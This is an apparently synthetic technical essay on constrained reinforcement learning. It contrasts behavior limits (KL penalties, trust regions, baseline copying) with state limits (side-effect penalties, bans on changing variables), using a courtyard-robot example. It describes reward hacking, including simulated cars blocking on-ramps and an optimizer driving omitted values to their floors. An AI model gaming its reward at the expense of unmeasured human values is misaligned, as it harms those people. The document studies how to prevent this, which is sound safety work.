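# Limiting Behavior versus Limiting Effects: Two Kinds of Conservatism in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

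## What are the two ways of keeping an optimizer close to what is known to be safe?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. People write the reward by hand or fit it to examples, and it almost never includes everything they care about. An agent that pursues the reward hard enough can damage what the reward leaves out. One response is conservatism, which means keeping the agent close to something the designers already know to be acceptable instead of trying to complete the reward.

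A behavior limit restricts how far the agent may depart from a trusted way of acting. A state limit restricts how much chosen features of the world, such as the temperature of a room or the condition of a vase, may change. Either can be a hard constraint or a penalty subtracted from the reward.

Behavior limits are routine in training language models. Developers score a model's outputs with a reward model trained on outputs of an earlier version, and subtract a penalty that grows as the new outputs drift from that version's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this the most common solution for rewards of that kind. State limits come mostly from research on side effects, which are changes in the world that the objective neither requires nor refers to. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*,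 Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the stock example of a robot that should carry a box across a room without breaking vases, even though its reward doesn't include vases.

### Policies, returns and omitted values

The usual model of the setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for every pair of state and action, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because one can always enlarge the state to include whatever history matters, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

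For example, a delivery robot working around a courtyard can, at every step, keep to the west corridor or take a quicker route across a flower bed. One crossing ruins the bed permanently. The state consists of two state variables, the robot's position and whether the bed is intact. Some papers call state variables "attributes" or "features".

The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. In the normalized form that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, the return of policy π under reward R is

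J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over everything random, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The (1 − γ) in front only rescales the sum, so that a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1. Murphy offers a helpful reading of the discount: it is as if the whole interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The courtyard has γ = 0.99. On that reading a run lasts 100 steps on average, and a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as one now.

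The proxy objective is the reward the optimizer actually receives. In the courtyard, it rewards speed. The courtyard's owners also care about the flowers, but the proxy has no term for them. This omitted value is 1 for every step on which the flower bed is intact and 0 for every step after it is ruined.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build the same gap into a formal model. People care about all L attributes of the model's world, but the agent's objective depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. The others are "unmentioned attributes". In one example, a system recommends content, and four things matter: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and leave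 the other two out. Such omissions happen because some values are hard to measure, and have little to do with carelessness.

A proxy can also fail without leaving out a separate variable. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. But when the optimizer maximizes average speed alone, the autonomous cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely and average speed rises, while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a baseline policy, a known way of acting that the designers consider acceptable.

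### The occupancy measure

Returns are sums over time, which makes it awkward to see how two policies differ. The occupancy measure does away with the time index. For each pair of state and action it gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The shares add up to 1, so μ is a probability distribution. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in the courtyard example. Adding the shares of all the actions in a state gives the state occupancy, the share of time the agent spends in that state. On Murphy's reading of the discount, each run ends at random with probability 0.01 per step, and μ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s taking action a at the last step of the run.

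The return is the average reward under this distribution. To see why, write the return out as a sum over steps and, within each step, over pairs of state and action. Each term is a discount, times the probability of the pair at that step, times R(s, a). Since R(s, a) is the same at every step, one can collect all the terms that belong to one pair, and the factor that then multiplies R(s, a) is exactly μ(s, a). Hence

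J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

with the sum running over all pairs. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) treats this as a well-known result and proves it both for discounted returns and for long-run averages.

The derivation holds for any reward function R, including one that nobody has written down. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return on speed, on flowers, and on any other value that is a function of states and actions. This is the main reason for using occupancy measures to discuss omitted values. However, the state description has to include the condition of the flower bed. If it records only the robot's position, a courtyard with flowers and one without are the same state, and μ has no entry for the share of time the bed is ruined.

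We can also recover the policy from μ. In any state the agent visits, the probability of an action is the state-action pair's share divided by the state's share. We can therefore work with the set of achievable occupancy measures instead of the set of policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes this set as a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, on which every reward is a linear function. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at some corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. Unrestrained optimization of a proxy can therefore end at a corner, which may be far from a moderate baseline that mixes its actions.

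Now the numbers for the courtyard. The baseline policy crosses the bed with probability 0.001 per step. A new policy, trained for speed, crosses with probability 0.01. Suppose that both keep crossing at the same rate after the bed is gone, that the bed starts intact, and that ruin counts from the step after the first crossing. If the crossing probability is p, the bed is still intact at step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. Summing the discounted series gives

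share of time with a ruined bed = γp / (1 − γ + γp)

For the baseline this is 0.00099/0.01099, about 9.0%, and for the new policy it is 0.0099/0.0199, about 49.7%. The return on the omitted value, the flowers, falls from 0.910 to 0.503. Changing the robot's behavior by less than one percentage point at each step lowers that return by roughly 41 percentage points, because the first crossing does all the damage and the damage is permanent. Treating the baseline as acceptable also means accepting its 9%.

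### Three measures of difference

A limit on departure from a baseline needs a number for how far apart two probability distributions are. Three such numbers recur in this literature. Write P for the new policy's distribution and Q for the baseline's:

Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Chi-squared divergence: χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

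Total variation has the plainest meaning. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The other two have no upper limit, and swapping P and Q changes their values. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, show that all three belong to one family: each is an average, taken under Q, of some function of the ratio x = P/Q. The function is |x − 1|/2 for total variation, x log x for KL and (x − 1)² for chi-squared. They also collect the inequalities that connect the three, among them

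2 · TV² ≤ KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ χ²

so a cap on chi-squared is also a cap on KL, and a cap on KL is also a cap on total variation. The reverse does not hold.

For the two crossing robots, with natural logarithms, the values are as follows.

| What is compared | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of crossing at a single step | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Share of time with the bed intact or ruined | 0.407 | 0.55 | 2.02 |

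The top row is an action-distribution divergence, which is the difference between two policies' action probabilities in each state, averaged over states. (Here the difference is the same in every state, so averaging doesn't change it.) The bottom row comes from the occupancy measures, reduced to the one variable that matters for the flowers. In every column, a limit that allows the new policy's actions may be far too tight to allow its effect on the bed.

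The columns differ most in how they treat rare events. If the new policy's crossing probability stays at 0.01 and the baseline's falls tenfold to 0.0001, total variation between the action probabilities rises only from 0.009 to 0.0099, while KL rises from 0.014 to 0.036 and chi-squared from 0.081 to 0.98. If the baseline never crosses, total variation is still only 0.01, but KL and chi-squared are infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the KL penalty on an event grows linearly with the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it.

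Rare events deserve this attention because confidence in the proxy comes from the baseline's record. A proxy that tracks the true reward wherever the baseline goes may be badly wrong elsewhere. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show formally that a correlation between proxy and true reward does not constrain the true reward on state-action pairs the baseline never visits, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

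### What is measured, and against what

"Stay close to what is safe" hides two separate choices. One is the quantity to measure. The other is the yardstick, the thing to compare it with. Krakovna and colleagues make the separation explicit for state limits. In their scheme the agent receives, at each step,

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, s′ is a reference state, d is a measure of deviation from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer can choose s′ and d independently. The reference can be the state in which the agent started, or the state that the world would have reached by now had the agent done nothing. For the courtyard the choice matters as soon as there is a frost. Measured against the starting state, a bed that the frost has killed counts as a deviation, whoever is to blame. Measured against inaction it does not, since the flowers would have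 died anyway.

d can track what remains possible rather than the condition of the bed itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarizes two such proposals: relative reachability, which penalizes a loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, and attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could do on a set of auxiliary rewards. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) instead propose describing the world by billions of variables, none of which needs to be measured precisely, and comparing their expected values with those in a world where the AI was never turned on. They hope that any large impact would disturb most of these variables.

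Behavior limits involve the same two choices, and it helps to lay the cases side by side.

| Restraint | Quantity measured | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in language-model training | Probabilities of outputs | The initial model |
| Occupancy penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Share of time in each state, or each state-action pair | A baseline policy |
| Side-effect penalty, starting-state version (Krakovna and colleagues) | State of the world, or what is still reachable from it | The state at deployment |
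| Side-effect penalty, inaction version (Krakovna and colleagues) | The same | The state that doing nothing would have produced |
| Low-impact proposal (Armstrong and Levinstein) | Billions of variables | The world without the AI |

The occupancy penalty combines features of both kinds of limit. It uses a policy as its reference, as a behavior limit does, but it resembles a state limit because it measures where a policy leads. It can detect damage to the bed even if nobody listed the bed as something to protect, provided the state description includes it. In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, it generally protected the true reward better than a penalty on action probabilities did. The inaction version of the side-effect penalty is also a hybrid, because it measures states but uses a policy of doing nothing to generate the reference state. The quantity measured is therefore the most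 reliable way to distinguish the two kinds of conservatism.

A second new robot, which never touches the bed, shows this. Wherever the baseline takes the west corridor, this robot takes the equally harmless east corridor, which the baseline never uses. At every step its action probabilities are as far from the baseline's as possible, with a total variation of 1 and infinite KL and chi-squared. A strict behavior limit therefore forbids it, but a state limit on the bed allows it, because the bed is intact 100% of the time, compared with 91% under the baseline.

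The occupancy comparison depends on how the state is described. If the state includes the robot's position, the east-corridor robot is far from the baseline, because it spends its time in places where the baseline never goes. If the state includes only the condition of the bed, the total variation is only 0.09, and that difference is an improvement. None of the three divergences distinguishes improvement from harm, so a penalty based on them penalizes healthier flowers just as it penalizes ruined ones.

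A state limit avoids this defect only if the designer has listed the right variable. A limit that protects the courtyard's fountain and gate but not its bed would allow both the east-corridor robot and the robot that crosses the bed.

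## How do constrained reinforcement learning methods keep a policy near a baseline?

A designer can write a limit on behavior or on states as a cap on an expected cost, using a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines this as an ordinary Markov decision process with added cost functions, C₁ to Cₘ, and a limit dᵢ for each. A cost function has the same form as a reward function, so J(π, Cᵢ) is a policy's expected cost just as J(π, R) is its return. A policy is feasible if J(π, Cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ for every i, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return.

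### Capping an expected cost

This problem has an exact solution in a small environment with known transition probabilities, but the usual step-by-step methods don't find it. They rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the best way to continue from a state does not depend on anything outside that continuation. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) notes that constrained problems violate this principle. In the courtyard, for example, whether the robot may cross the flower bed depends on how much of the permitted damage it does elsewhere.

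Occupancy measures get around the difficulty, because return and cost are both linear in μ. The whole problem becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves routinely:

maximize Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′

Σ μ(s, a) Cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

μ(s, a) ≥ 0

The first condition requires the time spent in a state to match the time that flows into it, either because runs start there (ρ is the distribution over starting states) or because the agent arrives from another state. Any μ that satisfies this condition corresponds to some policy.

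Suppose the courtyard robot receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it crosses the bed and 0 for each step in the corridor. The designer sets a cost of 1 for each step on which the bed is ruined and caps the share of such steps at the baseline's 9.0%. If x is the share of steps on which the robot crosses an intact bed, the flow condition makes the share of steps with a ruined bed γx/(1 − γ), or 99x, so the cap limits x to about 0.0009. The robot then crosses an intact bed with probability 0.001, exactly as the baseline does. But once the bed is ruined, crossing adds no further cost, so the optimal robot crosses at every step.

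The flowers do exactly as well as under the baseline, but the share of steps spent crossing rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. Each crossing brings mud indoors, so the owners get 91 times as much mud, even if they dislike it, because no cost function includes it. A constrained Markov decision process limits only the costs that someone has specified, so the optimizer can sacrifice anything else to increase reward.

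The choice of cost determines whether the constraint limits states or behavior. For a state limit, the cost is 1 whenever a protected variable has changed, as in the bed example. For a behavior limit, the cost of action a in state s can be log(π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)), where π_b is the baseline policy. The expected value of this cost is the KL form of the action-distribution divergence, averaged over the states the new policy visits. Because this cost depends on the policy, the program is no longer linear, but it is still convex, so any local optimum is also global. The constraint can instead cap a divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which is the constrained counterpart of the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use.

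There is a second way to write the problem, the Lagrangian, which turns a cap into a price. For a single cost it is

L(π, ν) = J(π, R) − ν · ( J(π, C) − d )

where ν, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The agent maximizes L while a separate rule adjusts the price:

νₖ₊₁ = max( 0, νₖ + α · ( J(πₖ, C) − d ) )

with α a step size. The price climbs while the policy exceeds the cap and falls while it stays below. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at the end of this process is sure to respect the cap. The policies along the way may not, which matters if the agent learns in the real world.

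Guessing a fixed penalty weight instead of adjusting it works badly in the courtyard example. At any weight below 100/99, about 1.01, the robot does best by walking straight over the bed, and the bed ends up ruined 99% of the time. At any higher weight, the robot never touches an intact bed. No fixed weight singles out the 9% that the designer wanted. Achiam and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, it heavily violated the constraint, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

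The cap applies to an average over runs, so a policy can meet it while doing great damage in a few of them. Constraints that must hold in every state visited are stricter. The cap also discounts late damage. If the robot leaves the bed alone for 500 steps and then permanently ruins it, the normalized cost is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that discounted costs steer the search towards policies that are safe only in the short term, and they use long-run averages instead.

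### Trust regions

The linear program needs one variable per state-action pair and a complete model of the environment. A robot with a neural-network policy has too many states to list and no complete model, so in practice algorithms improve the policy in small steps, each using experience collected with the current policy.

The central quantity is the advantage A_π(s, a). It is the amount by which the expected discounted total changes if the agent takes action a once in state s and then follows π, compared with following π from the start. Achiam and colleagues use a known identity that expresses the difference between any two policies through it. In normalized returns it reads

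J(π′, R) − J(π, R) = average of A_π(s, a), with states from the visits of π′ and actions from π′

The trouble is that nobody knows which states π′ will visit until it runs. Trust region policy optimization, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore uses the visits of the current policy πₖ as a stand-in, and permits only policies for which the stand-in should be good. Each update chooses the policy π that

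maximizes the average of Aₖ(s, a), with states from the visits of πₖ and actions from π

subject to: average over those states of KL( π(·|s) ‖ πₖ(·|s) ) ≤ δ

The policies that satisfy the constraint form the trust region, and δ sets its size. This is a behavior limit measured relative to the previous policy. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how much a single update can lower the return on R, the reward used in training. The drop in normalized return is at most √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest absolute value, across states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

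Constrained policy optimization extends the update to named costs. It adds one condition for each:

J(πₖ, Cᵢ) + average of the cost advantage of π, over the visits of πₖ ≤ dᵢ

The left side predicts the new policy's cost from data collected under the old one. The prediction can be wrong, since a change in actions also changes the visits, but the same argument bounds the error. After an update, the true cost satisfies

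J(πₖ₊₁, Cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)

where ε_C is the counterpart of ε for the cost. (Achiam and colleagues state the bound for returns without the factor 1 − γ in front, so their denominator is (1 − γ)².)

In the courtyard example, raising the crossing probability from the baseline's 0.001 to 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 0.014. A trust region with δ = 0.02 therefore allows this step, and if the reward is speed alone, nothing else prevents it. If the ruined bed is made a cost and capped at 10%, constrained policy optimization rules out the step, because its predicted cost is 83%. The method would let the crossing probability rise only to about 0.0011, where the true cost is 9.99%.

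The prediction is therefore useful here, but the worst-case bound is not. With δ set to the size of the step, 0.014, and ε_C at 0.81, the bound permits a violation of about 13 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. It becomes informative only for much smaller steps or for costs that depend little on the action taken. It also covers only named costs. For an unnamed cost, the update has no condition on the predicted change, and it was such a condition that stopped the robot.

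Achiam and colleagues also replace the exact update with an approximation. They treat reward and cost as linear near the current policy and the KL divergence as quadratic, solve the simplified problem, and shrink the step until the estimated constraints hold. If a bad step makes the policy violate a constraint, the next update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. They tested the method on simulated robots, from a point mass to a simple humanoid, in the circle task and a task of collecting apples while avoiding bombs. It kept the cost close to its limit in every environment. An adjustable multiplier usually brought the cost to its limit eventually but let it exceed the limit during training. Starting the multiplier very high, at 1,000, kept the simplest robot within the limit but substantially reduced its reward. Plain trust region optimization, which had no information about the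 costs, violated the limits.

Later work found weak points in this. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, object that no theory covers the gap between the original constraints and their linear and quadratic substitutes. Their method first improves the policy, even if the result breaks a constraint, and then projects it back onto the safe set. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1. They derive a replacement bound for long-run averages, but their proof assumes that the agent can always get back from any state to any other. Irreversible damage, such as a permanently ruined flower bed, breaks that assumption, and it is among the things people most want to prevent.

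### Drift over repeated updates

A trust region limits how far one update can change the policy. The region is then centered on the new policy, so it does not by itself limit how far the policy can end up from where training began.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove in *Deep SPI* that limiting the size of each policy update need not prevent an agent from reaching the optimum. Each update may multiply the probability of any action by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. If the sets of states and actions are finite, the starting policy gives every action some probability, and the updates take all states into account, then the return never falls and the policies converge to the optimal value. This holds for every such C, however close to 1. The theorem is meant to reassure, but if the reward omits something, it means that cautious steps can still lead the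 agent to the optimum of the wrong reward.

If C = 1.1 in the courtyard and speed is the only reward, every update raises the crossing probability by the full 10% permitted. The first update raises it from 0.001 to 0.0011, a KL divergence of about 0.000005, which hardly any monitor of single updates would flag. After 25 updates the probability exceeds 0.01, and after 66 the robot crosses more often than not.

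Measuring the distance from the original baseline instead, as the KL penalty in language-model training does, stops this drift. A cap of 0.014 on the KL divergence from the first policy holds the robot's crossing probability at 0.01, no matter how many updates follow. The robot still ruins the bed 50% of the time, so stopping the drift does not make the resulting policy acceptable.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) argue that when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, a uniform limit around a fixed baseline is too conservative, while a limit around a moving baseline leads to the same policy as no limit. They prefer to keep the baseline fixed and let the permitted departure depend on how much evidence supports it.

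### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

This idea comes from research on safe policy improvement, where the agent has a dataset collected by running the baseline policy and can't collect more before deployment. It must produce a new policy that, with high probability, scores about as well as the baseline or better.

The main danger is relying on an estimate built on too little data. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the baseline rarely takes a certain action, and the learned model of the environment wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a region where the true rewards are negative. A policy optimized against that model goes straight to that region.

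Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, prevent this with a simple rule:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the observed frequencies.
3. Mark every pair with a count below a threshold n.
4. For marked pairs, copy the baseline's probability. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
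5. Re-estimate the values under the resulting policy and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

They illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate rests on too few observations, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 3 is the best of the well-documented actions and receives the combined probability of actions 2 and 3. A variant of the rule also lets the agent drop a poorly documented action that looks bad, which would set action 1's probability to zero. This variant did better in most experiments but has no safety proof.

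The theorem for the basic rule concerns V(π), the expected discounted total reward of π in the real environment (without the factor 1 − γ), and V̂(π), the same total in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy π satisfies V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = ( 4 V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2/n) · log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ V̂(π) − V̂(π_b) ]

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, not the size of a trust region as before. V_max is the largest possible total, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term accounts for estimation error. It shrinks as the threshold n rises, because the agent then departs from the baseline only where it has seen many examples. The bracket is the improvement the model predicts, which offsets the error. A higher threshold usually reduces this improvement too, and at an infinite threshold the algorithm returns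 the baseline.

The proof treats each stretch in which the agent copies the baseline as one compound action. Because the baseline produced the data, the data show where such stretches lead, even when the individual actions within them are rare. The estimation error for any policy that obeys the copying rule is then at most half of the first term, and the proof applies this bound once to the new policy and once to the baseline.

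In their first experiment, Laroche and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The baseline scores 0.4, and the best possible policy scores 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets of each size and measured the average score and the average of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but it produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even with very large datasets, because some state-action pairs occurred only once or twice. With baseline copying, the average of the worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline, except when a low threshold was used with datasets of only 10 trajectories.

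The theorem does not account for this success. For the grid, with n = 20, δ = 0.05 and a largest total of 1, the first term of ζ is about 128, which permits any loss. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of around 33 million observations per pair. The formula shows why copying helps and how the error scales, but the evidence that a threshold of 20 suffices is experimental. In randomly generated environments with a near-optimal baseline, the method's worst runs fell somewhat below the baseline, though every competitor did worse.

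### Softer limits and unknown baselines

A hard threshold treats a pair with 19 observations quite differently from one with 20. Nadjahi and colleagues replace it with a budget in each state:

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ b

Here b is the budget, and e(s, a) bounds the estimation error for the pair, varying inversely with the square root of the number of times the pair was observed. Suppose b = 0.5 in an environment of the grid's size, with a 5% chance of error. The agent can then shift any amount of probability between two actions with 1,000 observations each, but only about 0.19 between two actions with 10 each.

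Two guarantees limit how far the new policy's true value can fall below the baseline's. The first applies when, under the model's estimate of the baseline's values, the new policy's actions are on average at least as good as the baseline's in every state. The shortfall is then at most b · V_max/(1 − γ). The second doesn't need that condition, but it requires an extra assumption about how errors spread from state to state, and it worsens with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

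The rule also assumes that the designer knows the baseline's action probabilities, but records of doctors or call-center staff show only the actions they took. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the probabilities from the observed frequencies. This adds a second error term to the guarantee. The term shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows, but no choice of threshold or budget can remove it. They explain that it is necessary because otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had generated it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

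Their helicopter simulation, which gives a higher reward for landing closer to a target corner, allows a direct comparison. Each row summarizes 1,000 datasets. The "worst 1%" columns give the score that 99% of the trained policies exceed.

| Method | Average, 3,000 transitions | Worst 1% | Average, 10,000 transitions | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline itself | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
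| Threshold, known baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Budget, known baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Threshold, baseline estimated by a neural network | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Budget, baseline estimated by a neural network | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

The budget performs better than the threshold in every comparison. Using an estimated baseline reduces performance only slightly with 10,000 transitions, but with 3,000 it leaves 24% of policies worse than the original under the budget and 42% under the threshold.

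Recent work mostly improves the statistics or applies the idea in new settings. Delgrange and colleagues extend it to agents that keep learning online with neural networks, and their algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods on 57 Atari games. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to reduce the data needed. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) presents a learner that can abstain in some cases and leave those decisions to the baseline. It adopts the resulting policy only if a lower confidence bound supports an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

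The same reasoning has been applied to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and a scoring rule picks one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes using more than one answer only when a lower confidence bound on the improvement over ordinary sampling (N = 1) is positive. The method's guarantee of doing no worse than ordinary sampling holds in the limit of large samples.

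### Safe according to which reward?

In all these results, "safe" means that V(π) is not much lower than V(π_b), where V is computed from one particular reward. The guarantee protects against errors in estimating that reward and its consequences. If the reward omits something valuable, the theorem still holds when the estimates are perfect, but it does not protect what was omitted.

The courtyard robot shows how this happens. Suppose the baseline has run for 10,000 steps, the recorded rewards are for speed only, and n = 20. The dataset will contain about nine crossings of an intact bed. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm copies the baseline's crossing probability of 0.001, and the risk to the flowers does not change. If the dataset grows to a million steps, it will contain about 910 such crossings. That is enough data for the algorithm to estimate reliably that crossing is fast,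 so the new policy crosses at every opportunity and the bed is ruined 99% of the time. The theorem still holds, because the robot is faster than the baseline.

Copying the baseline therefore protects unmeasured values, but only because the algorithm has too little data about the measured reward in those states. More data frees the policy to depart from the baseline, which removes the protection. A designer who expects "safe policy improvement" to protect flowers would get the least protection in the states with the most data.

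Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the guarantee to d separate rewards. With high probability, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most a small margin on each of them. They combine the budget from Nadjahi and colleagues with a condition for each reward that the new policy's average advantage over the baseline, estimated from the data, must not be negative in any state. If the records include the state of the flower bed as a second reward, this condition prevents the robot from crossing an intact bed with a probability above 0.001.

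A guarantee on the weighted sum of the rewards would not be enough. If speed has a weight of 1 and flowers a weight of 0.5, the baseline scores 0.456 and the robot that always crosses scores 1.005, so that robot would satisfy the guarantee. Satija and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They still let the user choose weights to decide what to maximize, but they keep a separate condition on each reward, so badly chosen weights can't push any single reward far below the baseline.

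Protecting more rewards takes little extra data, because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards. Adding log(1,000) inside the square root of the earlier formula, to protect 1,000 rewards instead of one, widens the error term for the 5 × 5 grid by about 13%. Computing time, however, grows in proportion to the number of rewards. Satija and colleagues tested the method on a grid task and on hospital records of sepsis treatment, where the policy decides on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure.

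This approach takes its limits from the baseline's own performance. Constrained Markov decision processes instead require the designer to know suitable limits in advance, which Satija and colleagues call their major limitation. If a designer does want a specific limit, the algorithm can check whether the data are sufficient to guarantee it and return "no solution found" if they aren't. In every case, it needs a record of the reward in question. For the flowers, someone must have recorded whether the bed was still intact while the baseline was running.

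## How can an optimizer be barred from moving parts of the world?

A hard state limit prohibits the optimizer from changing certain state variables at all. Someone must be able to tell whether the flowers have changed, but nobody has to record how the baseline treated them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what such a ban achieves in the model mentioned earlier, where people care about L attributes of the world and the proxy covers only J of them.

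The model has no separate actions and no chance events. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, keeps the attributes from all growing together, because C also rises with each one. Every attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. The robot moves along a continuous path of feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that its method makes the proxy eventually approach the highest value the constraint allows, so their results apply to any optimizer that achieves this.

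### What happens to unmentioned attributes

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the state settles at some point, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose that content diversity is missing from a recommender's proxy but is still above its floor. The robot could lower diversity slightly and use the shared resource this frees to increase advertising revenue, which the proxy does include. The proxy would rise, so the state can't have been the best one for the proxy. The argument depends on attributes competing for the resource. If keeping an attribute high used none of it, the proof would give no reason for that attribute to fall.

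The floor may be tolerable, but Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For a utility level u, the condition concerns the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, and have a true utility of at least u. If this set is compact for every u, then a low enough floor under any one unmentioned attribute guarantees that true utility ends at or below u, whichever incomplete proxy the robot maximizes. The converse also holds. "Compact" means, loosely, that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Given some technical conditions, the sets are compact if returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less utility per unit of resource, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

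*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows the role of the floor with a two-attribute example. True utility is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, both floors are 0, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3) and a small gain for one that started at (2, 2). If the floor for y is lowered to −10, the proxy rises only slightly, since x can never exceed 4.32, but true utility falls to about −5.7. Lowering the floor further reduces true utility without limit.

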